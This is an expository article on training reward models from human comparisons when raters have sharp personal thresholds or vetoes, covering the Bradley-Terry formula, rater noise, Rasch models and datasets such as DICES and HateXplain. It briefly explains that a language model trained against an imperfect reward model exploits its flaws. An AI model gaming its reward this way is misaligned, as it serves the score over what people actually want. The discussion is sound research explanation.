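# Learning reward models from people whose preferences have sharp personal thresholds

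## Reward models, comparisons and personal thresholds

A reward model is a program that gives each response to a prompt a numerical score. Developers train it to agree with human judgments, then use its scores to train a language model or to choose among a language model's outputs. The judgments are usually comparisons, in which a rater (an "annotator" in many papers) reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. A typical training set pools the choices of many raters without identifying who made each choice.

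Pooling does little harm when raters want roughly the same things and differ only by chance. It does more harm when raters have personal thresholds, points at which more of the same property turns from welcome to unacceptable. One reader of crime fiction may like a story better the more violent it gets, but put it down at the first torture scene. Another may stop at the first corpse, and a third may never stop. Learning a reward from such people is difficult, partly because of how the standard method turns choices into scores.

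### From comparisons to a trained language model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes it in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on good responses that people wrote. They then collect several responses per prompt, ask raters to compare them, and fit a reward model to the raters' choices. Finally, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

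Comparisons are popular because picking the better of two responses is easier than writing an ideal one. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model replied "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source. The rater chose the second. The dataset records the choice but not the reason, so nobody can tell from this one label whether the rater chose it for its accuracy, its caution or its fuller answer. When a rater rejects a response because it crossed a personal threshold, the label omits that reason too.

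To build the reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a recipe for training reasoning models, started from a language model with 72 billion parameters and went through the human comparisons only once, because longer training gave worse results. The reward model in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learned from only 18,891 comparisons by 1,819 people, or about ten per person, which is very little evidence of where any one person's limits lie.

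Some training needs no reward model of this kind. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses programs to check answers to maths, puzzle and coding problems and rewards the correct ones, but no program can check whether a story is too gory for a given reader. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. This does not solve the problem of personal thresholds, because DPO keeps the same assumption about how scores produce choices (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*).

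### The Bradley-Terry formula

That assumption is the Bradley-Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who in 1929 wrote of the "playing strengths" of competitors, and to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. In reward modelling the competitors are responses. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the probability that a rater prefers y to another response y′ is

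P(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A gap of 2.2 gives the higher-scoring response a 90% chance of winning, and a gap of 4.4 gives it about 99%.

The predicted choice between two responses depends only on the gap between their scores. Scores of 1.0 and −1.2 predict the same choices as scores of 101.0 and 98.8, so comparisons can fix the scores only up to a constant added to all of them. No particular score therefore means "unacceptable". The formula can represent a response losing to another one, but not a response that a rater would refuse whatever the alternative.

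Training consists of choosing the reward model's parameters to make the observed choices as probable as possible. For a comparison in which the rater preferred y⁺ to y⁻, the loss is

L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

and training lowers the sum of this quantity over all comparisons. With a gap of 2.2, the loss is about 0.1 when the rater chose the higher-scoring response and about 2.3 when the rater chose the other. Equal scores cost 0.69 either way.

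Suppose that 90 choices in 100 favour y over y′. For that pair alone, the total loss is lowest at a gap of 2.2, whether every rater picks y nine times in ten or ninety raters always pick y and the other ten never do. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out the assumptions about raters that the formula requires. Every response has one true utility. Each rater adds a personal bias to it, and the difference between a rater's biases on two responses is a fresh draw from a logistic distribution. A rater who turns down every gory response violates the last assumption, because that rater's bias always goes against the gory response.

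*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) puts the objection in terms of voting. The method treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth. But fitting one score to conflicting choices amounts to holding an election. With unlimited data, the winner is the response with the highest Borda count, which is the share of other responses it beats, averaged across all raters.

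Sun and colleagues point out that reward-model datasets have far fewer comparisons per item than public leaderboards that rank language models by the same formula. One such leaderboard had 1.7 million comparisons for 130 models, whereas a response in a reward-model dataset typically appears in a single comparison. A response's score therefore depends heavily on what the reward model has learned from similar text, and if few comparisons fall near a person's threshold, the scores there are largely extrapolated.

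### How the reward shapes the output

In the last stage of RLHF, developers look for a language model that earns a high average reward without straying far from the one they started with. A penalty on the distance between the two keeps it close. Liu and colleagues explain the reason: the reward model is imperfect, and a language model free to chase its scores will find responses that exploit the flaws. In the idealised case the result has a simple form, which Halpern and colleagues write as

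π*(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · e^(β·r(x, y)).

Here π_base is the starting model's probability of giving the response y, π* is the probability after training, and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. If the starting model gives two responses equally often and their rewards differ by 2.2, then at β = 1 the trained model gives the higher-scoring one nine times as often as the other. At β = 3 the ratio is more than seven hundred to one, so the trained model almost never gives the response that one rater in ten preferred. Raheja and Pochhi note that with no penalty, the optimum puts all the probability on the highest-scoring response.

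Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, since any increasing transformation of the scores has the same best response. That is true when a developer generates several responses and keeps the top one. Under the penalised objective, the size of the gaps between scores also matters. If a reward model scores a gory response only slightly below a mild one, the trained model will still sometimes produce the gory one.

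### Severity, thresholds, soft cutoffs and vetoes

Two numbers describe each response. Severity, s, is how much of a sensitive property the response has, from 0 to 1, such as how graphic its gore is or how harsh its slurs are. Quality, q, is how good the response is apart from its severity. Person i's threshold, τᵢ, is the severity at which that person's evaluation drops abruptly.

A soft cutoff is a threshold with a fixed price. Person i's utility is

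uᵢ(y) = q(y) when s(y) ≤ τᵢ, and
uᵢ(y) = q(y) − λᵢ when s(y) > τᵢ.

Someone whose penalty for slurs is λ = 2 will still pick a historical story with a slur over a clean one if it is otherwise more than two points better. A veto is a threshold, and no amount of other quality can make up for crossing it, so someone with a veto on slurs picks the clean story however dull it is.

Psychologists have studied something close to vetoes, which they call protected values. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, define them as values that people refuse to trade for any benefit. Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012), in *The price of your soul*, tried to buy such values with real money. They asked 43 adults to choose between paired statements, on matters from soft drinks to belief in God, and then either to name a price between $1 and $100 for signing a document that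 said the opposite or to decline to sell. Most responses were either a price of $1 or a refusal. Participants were willing to sell between 8% and 100% of their answers. When 28 of them answered again 6 to 14 months later, the values they had refused to sell were 96.4% consistent.

Some of the people who refused might have accepted a larger offer, since the offers stopped at $100. Baron and Leshner's interviews also suggest that "never" sometimes means a very large λ. They asked 50 students about 13 actions, such as felling an old-growth forest, and in 57% of cases the students answered that no benefit could ever justify the action. When asked to try, the students could think of a sufficient benefit for about half of these absolute answers, though they withdrew only about a tenth of them.

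Comparison data often cannot distinguish a soft cutoff from a veto. In a straddling pair, one response lies on each side of the person's threshold. If the soft cutoff's penalty λ is much larger than any difference in quality among the responses on offer, a person with a soft cutoff rejects the response beyond the threshold in every straddling pair, just as a person with a veto does. Their choices would differ only if the response beyond the threshold were exceptionally good. Pairs in which both responses lie beyond the threshold can provide some further evidence, because a person with a soft cutoff still prefers the better response, while a person with a veto may find both equally worthless.

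### How thresholds differ between people

People differ most visibly in where the threshold lies. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examined posts that raters had labelled hateful, offensive or normal. The raters had also highlighted the words that justified each label. Some pairs of raters highlighted exactly the same words but disagreed on whether the post was hateful or merely offensive. For *DisaBench* (2026), a test of language models for harms to disabled people, four raters put the categories of harm in almost the same order (rank correlation 0.99), but their median ratings of harmfulness ranged from 2 to 4. *Emo, Love, and God* (2017), a study of the online slang dictionary Urban Dictionary, avoided asking raters whether a definition was offensive, because people draw that line in different places. Its raters instead ranked definitions of the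 same word, and agreement rose.

These findings fit a model with one shared severity scale and a personal threshold τ on it, but the shared scale is an assumption that can fail. On the website Does the Dog Die, users vote on whether a film, book or game contains particular kinds of upsetting content. *Examining the Makeup of Media Trigger Warnings Online* (Zhang, He and Haq, 2025) found that these users disagree over some of the warnings. If two people disagree about whether a scene counts as torture, they differ about its severity s, even if they have the same τ.

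A person's evaluation can also fall more or less abruptly. Whipple (2023), in *I Spoil Movies and I'm Proud of it*, recalls founding Does the Dog Die in 2011 to help people avoid films in which a dog dies. The site now tracks more than 180 kinds of content. For a viewer who checks it before every film, a single dead dog may be enough to cause an immediate drop, which puts the threshold near zero. Distaste for gore, by contrast, may build up gradually. Replacing the sudden penalty λ with λ·σ(k(s − τ)) can capture this difference, with a larger k giving a steeper fall. At k = 100, the penalty rises from 10% to 90% of its full size over a severity range of 0.044. At k = 10, the range is 0.44, nearly half the scale, so it would be misleading to call this ordinary dislike a threshold.

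Research on protected values gives some support to the abrupt form. *Protected Values* (1997) proposed that such values are rules about actions, which would make people insensitive to quantity. Baron and Leshner cite studies in which people with a protected value for forests tended to say that destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one, which corresponds to a flat line beyond the threshold. In Baron and Leshner's own experiments, people held to these values less often when the harm was small or unlikely, as expected if the threshold is somewhat above zero.

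The size of the drop is the hardest of these to estimate from ordinary data. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (Kovacs, Kazemian and colleagues, 2025) matched content warnings from Does the Dog Die to film ratings on a scale from 0.5 to 5. Films with a warning for blood or gore scored about 0.15 points lower on average, but 1,000 randomly chosen users split about 57 to 43 between those who rated films with the warning higher and those who rated them lower. The small average penalty therefore combines opposite reactions. It probably also misses the people with the largest penalties, since viewers with a veto on gore seldom watch, and so seldom rate, gory films.

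### A running example

In an invented numerical example, a user asks for a horror story, and the four possible responses, y1 to y4, are each more graphic and better written than the last. Nine people in ten have no threshold in this range, so their utility equals the response's quality. One person in ten has a veto at τ = 0.5 and gives every response past it the same utility, −100.

| Response | Severity s | Quality q | Utility for nine people in ten | Utility for one person in ten |
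|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| y2 | 0.4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| y3 | 0.6 | 3 | 3 | −100 |
| y4 | 0.8 | 4 | 4 | −100 |

The two groups agree that y2 is better than y1. They disagree on the four straddling pairs, which compare y1 or y2 with y3 or y4. The majority prefers y4 to y3, while the minority has no preference between them. The best response is y4 for the majority and y2 for the minority.

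In this example, quality deliberately rises with severity, so the majority wants more of exactly what the minority refuses. The value −100 represents "no amount of quality is enough". With qualities between 1 and 4, each person would make practically the same choices if the value were −10, but the exact value greatly affects any average of utilities across people.

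## Telling threshold differences from noise in rater data

In the horror-story example, we assume that one person in ten has a veto at 0.5. A developer with real data sees only that some raters rejected y3 and others chose it. Personal thresholds could explain the split, but so could three other things.

Two raters may disagree about a story because one of them misread it or clicked at random. They may also have reacted identically but used the rating scale differently, so that one wrote "3" where the other wrote "4". Or they may object to different things, such as torture and cruelty to animals, and so rank the same stories in different orders. The data fit a personal threshold τ on a common severity scale only when raters rank the stories in the same order but start objecting at different points in it.

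| Explanation | Pattern in the data | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | A rater contradicts earlier answers, even on easy items | Rater identities, repeated items |
| Different use of the scale | Same order, different numbers, but raters accept and refuse the same items | Rater identities, many shared items, and a choice made without the scale |
| Different ideas of harm | Raters stick to different orders | Rater identities, many shared items, and reasons or interviews |
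| Different cut points | Same order, but raters stop accepting items at different points | Rater identities, many shared items across the whole severity range, and accept-or-refuse answers |

All four rows require knowing who gave which label, and many datasets do not record this. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) uses 9,553 bullying comments from Instagram, each labelled by five people. All five chose the same grade (mild, moderate or severe) for only 4.1% of the comments. Suppose a hundred comments each received three votes for "moderate" and two for "severe". The same two strict people may have cast the "severe" votes every time, or a different two each time. The dataset gives only vote counts, without rater identities, and the counts would be the same in both cases.

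### Repeated items and careless raters

The simplest check for carelessness is to show a rater the same item twice. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for raters who contradicted themselves in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. One PRISM rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Some PluriHarms prompts made the same request in different words. When one person rated both versions, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 cases, although these cases came from only three pairs of prompts.

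Ghafouri and colleagues found that such contradictions do not cancel out across many raters, as random ones would. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the less consistent half, and the correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Someone looking for personal thresholds could therefore mistake a rater with no settled opinion for a tolerant one with a high threshold.

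The correlation may also have a less worrying explanation, which is that some of the inconsistency comes from sharp thresholds. If a rater's threshold lies in the middle of the prompts, a small change of wording can move a prompt across it and make the rating jump. A strict rater who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 has fewer chances to be inconsistent. But sharp thresholds can't easily explain every case. For example, one rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version of it.

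Showing raters the same items twice can separate threshold differences from noise if the items cover the whole severity range. A rater with a sharp threshold might misjudge severity by about 0.05 (one standard deviation). This rater gives conflicting yes/no answers half the time when the item is exactly at the threshold, but only about 4% of the time when it is 0.1 away. A careless rater who answers at random one time in five contradicts an earlier answer 18% of the time, however mild or extreme the item. Contradictions therefore suggest a threshold if they cluster at one severity, and carelessness if they are spread evenly. A developer who only counts contradictions and drops the raters with the most may throw out people whose thresholds happen to lie near the test items.

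Other quality filters carry a similar risk. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked 123 people in the United States to judge the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. They then removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Speed is good evidence of carelessness, but identical labels are weaker evidence, because a person whose threshold lies above all 350 conversations would honestly call every one safe.

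Raters can also examine their own disagreements. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments in context, raters reviewed their labels alongside the other raters' choices and corrected their mistakes. They then sorted the remaining conflicts into compatible answers, conflicts that followed from an earlier one, and conflicts of neither kind. Conflicts caused by differing thresholds would fall into the last group. The method suits a small team, but a rater who sees that everyone else disagreed may call a sincere judgment a mistake.

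### Disagreement at the hate/offensive boundary

Muhumuza and colleagues make the most direct case that ordinary labelling disagreements come from thresholds. They use posts from HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts, each labelled hateful, offensive or normal by three crowdworkers. Raters disagreed on nearly half of the posts. In the test set, they disagreed on 950 posts, and in 405 of these (42.6%) they used only the labels "hateful" and "offensive". If they had picked among the three labels uniformly at random, about a quarter of the disputed posts would have split that way.

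This concentration is evidence against random clicking, but not against honest uncertainty. Raters who share a threshold but are unsure which side of it a post falls on will also disagree mostly near the boundary. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) describes a comparable pattern in ratings of how harmful model outputs were, where raters who disagreed usually differed by one step on the scale. Differing thresholds and uncertainty near a shared one would both produce that pattern. Muhumuza and colleagues also found disagreement on 67.9% of posts with the label "offensive", against 50.5% for "hateful" and 35.5% for "normal". But "offensive" is the middle label, so raters can confuse it with the label on either side.

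Muhumuza and colleagues' better evidence comes from the words that raters highlighted. They measured the overlap between two raters by dividing the number of words both had marked by the number either had marked. Among pairs who had split between "hateful" and "offensive", the overlap was at least 0.5 for 58.2% and at least 0.3 for 73.1%. It averaged 0.586 for raters who chose different labels and 0.568 for raters who chose the same one, a difference well within chance. If misreading had caused the disagreements, raters who chose different labels should have overlapped less.

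The highlights make careless reading an unlikely explanation for most of these splits. They are less useful for telling whether raters have different thresholds or different ideas of hatred. In a post with one slur, a rater who thinks any slur is hateful and a rater who thinks hatred requires a threat would both highlight the slur.

Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that, with three raters per post, a two-to-one split could still be one person's mistake. A stronger test would follow individual raters across posts. If thresholds differ, raters who label one disputed post "merely offensive" should tend to label other disputed posts the same way. HateXplain would allow a version of this test, since it identifies its raters and 106 of them labelled at least 50 training posts each.

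Muhumuza and colleagues also used the data to train three classifiers built on the language model BERT. One learned from majority labels and another from the share of raters who chose each label. The third had a separate output for each of the 106 frequent raters and averaged the outputs at test time.

| | Majority labels | Label shares | One output per rater, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all posts | 69.1% | 69.1% | 68.8% |
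| Accuracy, posts with full agreement | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy, posts with disagreement | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy, disputed "offensive" posts | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Confidence when wrong at the hate/offensive boundary | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that no change to the model can repair the labels and that the remedy is to change how raters are asked. The experiment is too weak to support such a general conclusion. It measures accuracy as agreement with the majority of three raters, so a model that correctly predicted the dissenter's label would be marked wrong. Averaging the 106 outputs also recombines what the model had learned separately, a limitation noted in the study. The third classifier may have learned many individual thresholds well, but the reported results don't include the comparison that would test this, between each output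 and its own rater's labels on new posts. The table does show that a model trained on majority labels is confidently wrong on contested posts, and that overall accuracy barely changes across training methods.

### Checking whether raters share an order

When raters differ only in their cut points, the sets of items they reject are nested, because a strict rater rejects everything that a lenient rater rejects. Suppose that one person calls 140 of the 350 DICES conversations unsafe and another calls 70 unsafe. If they rank the conversations in the same order and make no errors, all 70 are among the 140. If the two sets were unrelated, only about 28 would be. An overlap of 45, with each person rejecting many conversations that the other accepts, would mean either a lot of noise or different ideas of what is unsafe.

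DICES suits this kind of check unusually well because every rater in the 350-conversation set judged every conversation. (A companion set of 990 conversations has 60 to 70 ratings per conversation, but no rater saw them all.) Experts also graded each of the 350 conversations as benign, debatable, moderate or extreme, which gives a rough severity scale independent of the crowd. However, the crowd raters answered only "yes", "no" or "unsure" to 16 questions about possible harms, and a single "yes" made the conversation unsafe, although Muhumuza and colleagues describe DICES as having a graduated scale. Each person also rated each conversation only once, so we can't measure raters' consistency directly. Aroyo and colleagues write that separating sincere beliefs from rater error needs more work.

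One comparison in DICES looks like a difference in cut points. The experts' verdict and the crowd's majority vote differed on 34% of conversations. In 30% only the experts said "unsafe", and in 4% only the crowd did. Random errors might have produced some imbalance, but one this large suggests the experts set their cut point at a lower severity.

The raters in *DisaBench* ranked the categories of harm almost identically, so they too seem to share an order. But their rank correlation compares averages over only twelve categories, each with at least ten prompts, and averaging removes most of the disagreement about single items. When two of the raters judged whether a given model response was harmful, they disagreed on 27.2% of 525 responses. Their Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect) averaged 0.31. It was highest for physical harm and stereotyping and only 0.09 for pity. Different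 cut points alone would not explain why agreement depends so much on the kind of harm. Disabled people hold different views on when sympathy becomes condescension, and a single severity scale may not exist for pity.

### Estimating rater-specific thresholds

Comparing nested sets by hand becomes impractical when each rater has seen different items. Rasch models, which psychologists developed to score tests, estimate the items' severities and the raters' thresholds together. Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026), in *VETSCORE*, fitted one to ratings by veterinary students and practitioners. The raters judged 4,068 claims from AI answers to veterinary questions. On a scale from 1 to 5, they graded how much harm could follow if a claim was wrong and a vet acted on it. The model compares neighbouring scores:

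log [ Pₐ(k) / Pₐ(k − 1) ] = θₙ − τₐ,ₖ

Pₐ(k) is the probability that rater a gives claim n the score k. θₙ is the claim's potential for harm, which the model treats as the same for every rater. It corresponds to severity s but can take any value. τₐ,ₖ is the point on the same scale above which rater a is more likely to choose k than k − 1. Raters with different thresholds can therefore favor different scores for the same claim, even though θₙ is the same for both. If θₙ = 1, a rater whose threshold for a 4 is 0 is e¹, or about 2.7, times as likely to give a 4 as a 3, while a rater whose threshold is 2 is about 2.7 times as likely to give a 3 as a 4.

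Agreement among the veterinary raters was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.467 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But according to the fitted thresholds, each rater needed a more harmful claim for each higher score, with one exception, and the thresholds differed considerably between raters. Kartáč and colleagues conclude that the raters used the scale differently rather than scoring inconsistently.

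Much of the apparent noise was therefore systematic. But τₐ,ₖ could describe either how a person uses numbers or what that person will tolerate, and the formula doesn't distinguish between them. Kartáč and colleagues assumed that it describes how people use numbers, and replaced everyone's thresholds with the average before computing final scores. That correction is sensible for expert estimates of harm, but for readers of horror stories it might erase the thresholds that a developer wanted to learn. A developer can check by asking a question that doesn't involve the scale, such as whether the rater would read the story. If two people rate a story 3 and 4 and both would happily read it, they differ only in their use of numbers.

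A simpler version of the model needs fewer ratings per person. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, describe its use on the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which 11,143 people answered ten questions about social media comments, from whether a comment was respectful to whether it called for genocide. Each threshold is the sum of the question's difficulty, the answer option's position, and one offset for the rater, so a strict person's cut points all shift by the same amount. Psychometricians call this offset the rater's "severity", which is unrelated to the severity of a response. The restriction makes the model practical for thousands of raters, but the model cannot represent someone who is lenient about insults and strict about violence.

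Rasch models assume that all raters order the items alike, apart from random error. Sachdeva and Boudol treat a poor fit as a finding about the raters or the questions, not as a reason to loosen the model. A rater whose answers fit badly may be careless or may have a different idea of harm, and either way their estimated threshold means little. The fit needs checking even when agreement is high. When nine language models answered the corpus's question about violence, their alpha was 0.758, but the thresholds between the five answer options came out in the wrong order, which means the middle options were not working as steps on a scale.

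Standard versions of these models also assume that a rater stays the same from the first item to the last, as *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out. If a rater gets used to gore over an afternoon, their threshold moves. A model that ignores the order of the items will treat the change as noise around a fixed threshold, so it helps to record when each rating was made.

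### Perceived severity and use of the scale

In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) object to putting all raters on one scale. In their account, each rater perceives a response's underlying severity in a personal way, then turns that perception into a score. A Rasch model forces the perceptions into one order and treats departures from that order as error. Mishra and colleagues instead test whether higher scores from a person or group go with higher severity, judged against an outside reference such as expert verdicts.

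Monotonic precision area is based on the share of items at each score that the reference calls unsafe. If 10% of the items scored 1 are unsafe, 30% of those scored 2 and 60% of those scored 3, each step up the scale carries information. If the share is 30% at all three scores, the steps carry no information about what this reference calls unsafe. Weighted recall area measures the broader ability to give unsafe items higher scores than safe ones.

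Mishra and colleagues applied both to a set of AI-generated images that people of different ages, genders and ethnicities had rated for harm from 0 to 4. Latinx and East Asian raters separated the images experts judged safe from those they judged unsafe about as well as other groups did, but their intermediate scores followed the experts' verdicts less closely. Among East Asian raters, the share of unsafe images did not rise consistently between scores of 1 and 3. The usual statistics for comparing raters mostly missed this because they measure the broad separation and depend little on what each score means.

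Groups of Black raters scored lowest on both measures when compared with the other crowd raters, but not when compared with the experts. Carelessness would have lowered their scores in both comparisons, so a better explanation is that they and the rest of the crowd had different views of which images were harmful. A developer who used the crowd comparison to discard "unresponsive" raters would have removed a minority view, and Mishra and colleagues warn against using the measures that way.

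Monotonic precision area does not reliably separate sharp thresholds from noise, because it gives no credit for scores that a rater never uses. Someone with a veto might sincerely give 0 to every image below the threshold and 4 to every image above it, and would then fall short of the maximum even with perfect accuracy. A low value can therefore mean that a rater is confused about the middle of the scale or that the scale has no middle for that rater. The study also reports results for groups, not individuals, and a group average gives little information about where any one member's threshold lies.

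### When experts apply different criteria

Raters with the same training and instructions can still rank responses differently. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists practised with a detailed rubric for 90 minutes, then rated 360 AI responses to people describing mental health problems. They scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. The intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between responses, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. The psychiatrists disagreed most on responses about hallucinations, suicide and self-harm.

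The lowest figure was for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", or how clearly a response acknowledged an AI's limits. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 responses a score of 2. Rater A spread scores over 3, 4 and 5, and C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that A scored 4. Judged by the scores alone, this could pass for a typical difference in thresholds, with C strict and A lenient.

In interviews, Jafari and colleagues found that raters A and C were judging different properties. C gave high marks only when a response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not from a professional, which few responses did. A was satisfied if a response did not pose as therapy and suggested professional help. C did have a sharp cutoff, but no shift along a common scale would turn A's ratings into C's. A reward model with a personal τ for each psychiatrist on a single "boundaries" scale would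 represent C as extremely strict and still fail to predict which responses C would like. It would do better with a separate feature for whether the response contains a disclaimer.

Repeated items would not have revealed any of this, because a rater can apply an unusual interpretation of a criterion with perfect consistency, a general point made by Ghafouri and colleagues. Comparing how raters rank the items can reveal such an interpretation, but only if the ratings vary. A rater who gives nearly everything a 2 provides almost no ranking to compare, and the practical remedy then is to ask the rater what the score means.

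### Why yes/no labels cannot distinguish a step from a slope

Suppose a rater has passed all these checks and is consistent, shares the common order and reliably says "unacceptable" above a severity of 0.5. These labels do not show that the rater's evaluation drops abruptly at 0.5. For example, suppose two readers call a story unacceptable when their enjoyment of it, on a scale from 0 to 1, falls below 0.5. The stories are equally well written and differ only in gore.

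| Severity | Enjoyment, steady decline | Label | Enjoyment, sudden drop | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | acceptable | 1 | acceptable |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | acceptable | 1 | acceptable |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | unacceptable | 0 | unacceptable |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | unacceptable | 0 | unacceptable |

The two readers' labels match in every row, even though only the second reader has a personal threshold. A yes/no question forces readers to switch answers at some point, and the switch looks equally sharp whether the feeling behind it changes abruptly or gradually.

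More labels do not solve the problem. With many yes/no answers per person, a developer can fit an S-shaped curve for the probability of "unacceptable" at each severity and measure its steepness, but the steepness mostly reflects how reliably the person labels. If the reader whose enjoyment declines steadily judges each story carefully, their labels switch cleanly at 0.5 and the curve is nearly vertical. If the reader with the sudden drop misjudges severity by 0.15 (one standard deviation), they label a story at 0.6 "unacceptable" only about 75% of the time, and the curve is gentle. *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025) gives a model of this kind, with one parameter for a rater's strictness and another for how strongly their answers respond to differences between items. It treats the second parameter as part of the rater's capability, which is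 more accurate than interpreting it as the sharpness of a preference.

Pooling the labels makes individual thresholds even harder to detect. If everyone has an abrupt threshold and the thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of people who object to a story rises linearly with its severity. A smooth group curve can therefore come from raters who each have a sharp threshold.

Graded answers contain more of the missing information, and Muhumuza and colleagues recommend replacing the choice between "hateful" and "offensive" with a scale from 1 to 5. Raters must be asked how acceptable an item is, because their ratings of its severity would rise smoothly even if they reject everything past a threshold. Even then, a rater who gives only 1s and 5s may have a threshold or may just tend to use the ends of the scale. Comparing items on the same side of the threshold avoids this problem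 because it requires no numerical ratings. Given equally good stories at severities of 0.2 and 0.4, both below the threshold, a reader whose approval declines steadily with severity picks the milder one, while a reader whose approval drops suddenly at the threshold has no preference.

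## What a Bradley-Terry reward learns from one person with a threshold

Suppose a developer trains a reward model only on comparisons from one rater, whose evaluation drops at a sharp threshold. Because the data contain no disagreement between people, any error in the learned threshold comes from the Bradley-Terry formula, the network or the choice of comparisons.

If the rater of the four horror stories instead has a soft cutoff at τ = 0.5 with a penalty of λ = 6, the utilities of y1 to y4 are 1, 2, −3 and −2. A rater who chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula with these utilities picks y2 over y1 73% of the time, y2 over y3 99.3% of the time, and y4 over y3 73% of the time.

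### A score can jump at the threshold

The scores in a Bradley-Terry model can change arbitrarily fast with content. For example, a story at severity 0.501 can score 6 points less than an equally good one at 0.500. The logistic function is smooth, but that only means the choice probability changes smoothly with the gap between two scores.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that some Bradley-Terry reward reproduces a set of choice probabilities if and only if each response can be given a positive number h such that the odds of preferring y to y′ equal h(y)/h(y′). For our rater, h is e^q up to the threshold and e^(q−6) beyond it. The condition allows this drop, by a factor of about 400, because similar responses need not have similar values of h. Pukdee and colleagues also prove that with unlimited data and a model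 flexible enough to contain the right reward, training recovers the correct probabilities for the kinds of pairs that the data cover.

The formula therefore suits one person with a soft cutoff. It fits a strict veto only in the limit as h approaches 0 past the threshold, because a rater who never picks a story there would need h = 0, and h must be positive.

### Infinite gaps

Suppose the rater makes five comparisons between a mild story and one past the threshold, and picks the mild story every time. A gap of 6 between the two stories' scores gives a total loss of about 0.012, and a gap of 10 gives about 0.0002. Every increase in the gap lowers the loss, so the best-fitting gap is infinite.

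The same happens with larger sets of responses. Glickman (2026), in *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players*, cites the classical condition for finite scores, that every group of competitors must both beat and lose to competitors outside it. A veto violates this condition because the stories below the threshold never lose to those above it. A soft cutoff often violates it too in a small dataset. Our rater picks y3 over y2 only about once in 150 comparisons, so 20 comparisons have an 87% chance of including no such choice. Butler, in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, gives a graph-based procedure for analysing such data.

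Developers get finite scores by regularising, which means training in a way that discourages extreme values. One of Glickman's methods adds δ imaginary wins in each direction for every pair of competitors. If there are only two responses and one has beaten the other n times without a loss, the fitted gap between their scores is log((n + δ)/δ). Glickman suggests choosing δ by deciding how likely a second win should be after a single observed win. A probability of 99% gives δ = 1/98, and 75% gives δ = 1/2.

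| Comparisons, all won by the mild story | Fitted gap, δ = 1/98 | Fitted gap, δ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| 50 | 8.5 | 4.6 |
| 500 | 10.8 | 6.9 |

These numbers depend only on δ and on how often the developer repeated the comparison, not on the rater's actual penalty. A rater with λ = 20 and a rater with a veto would both produce them.

The length of training can have the same effect in a neural reward model. *Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) shows that when a network can rank every pair in a finite dataset correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up its scores. The slope of the loss falls from 0.5 when the gap between a pair's scores is zero to 0.0025 when the gap is 6, so the gap grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. Training for one pass through the data will usually produce a smaller drop at the threshold than training for ten.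 Limiting the range of the network's outputs also limits the drop.

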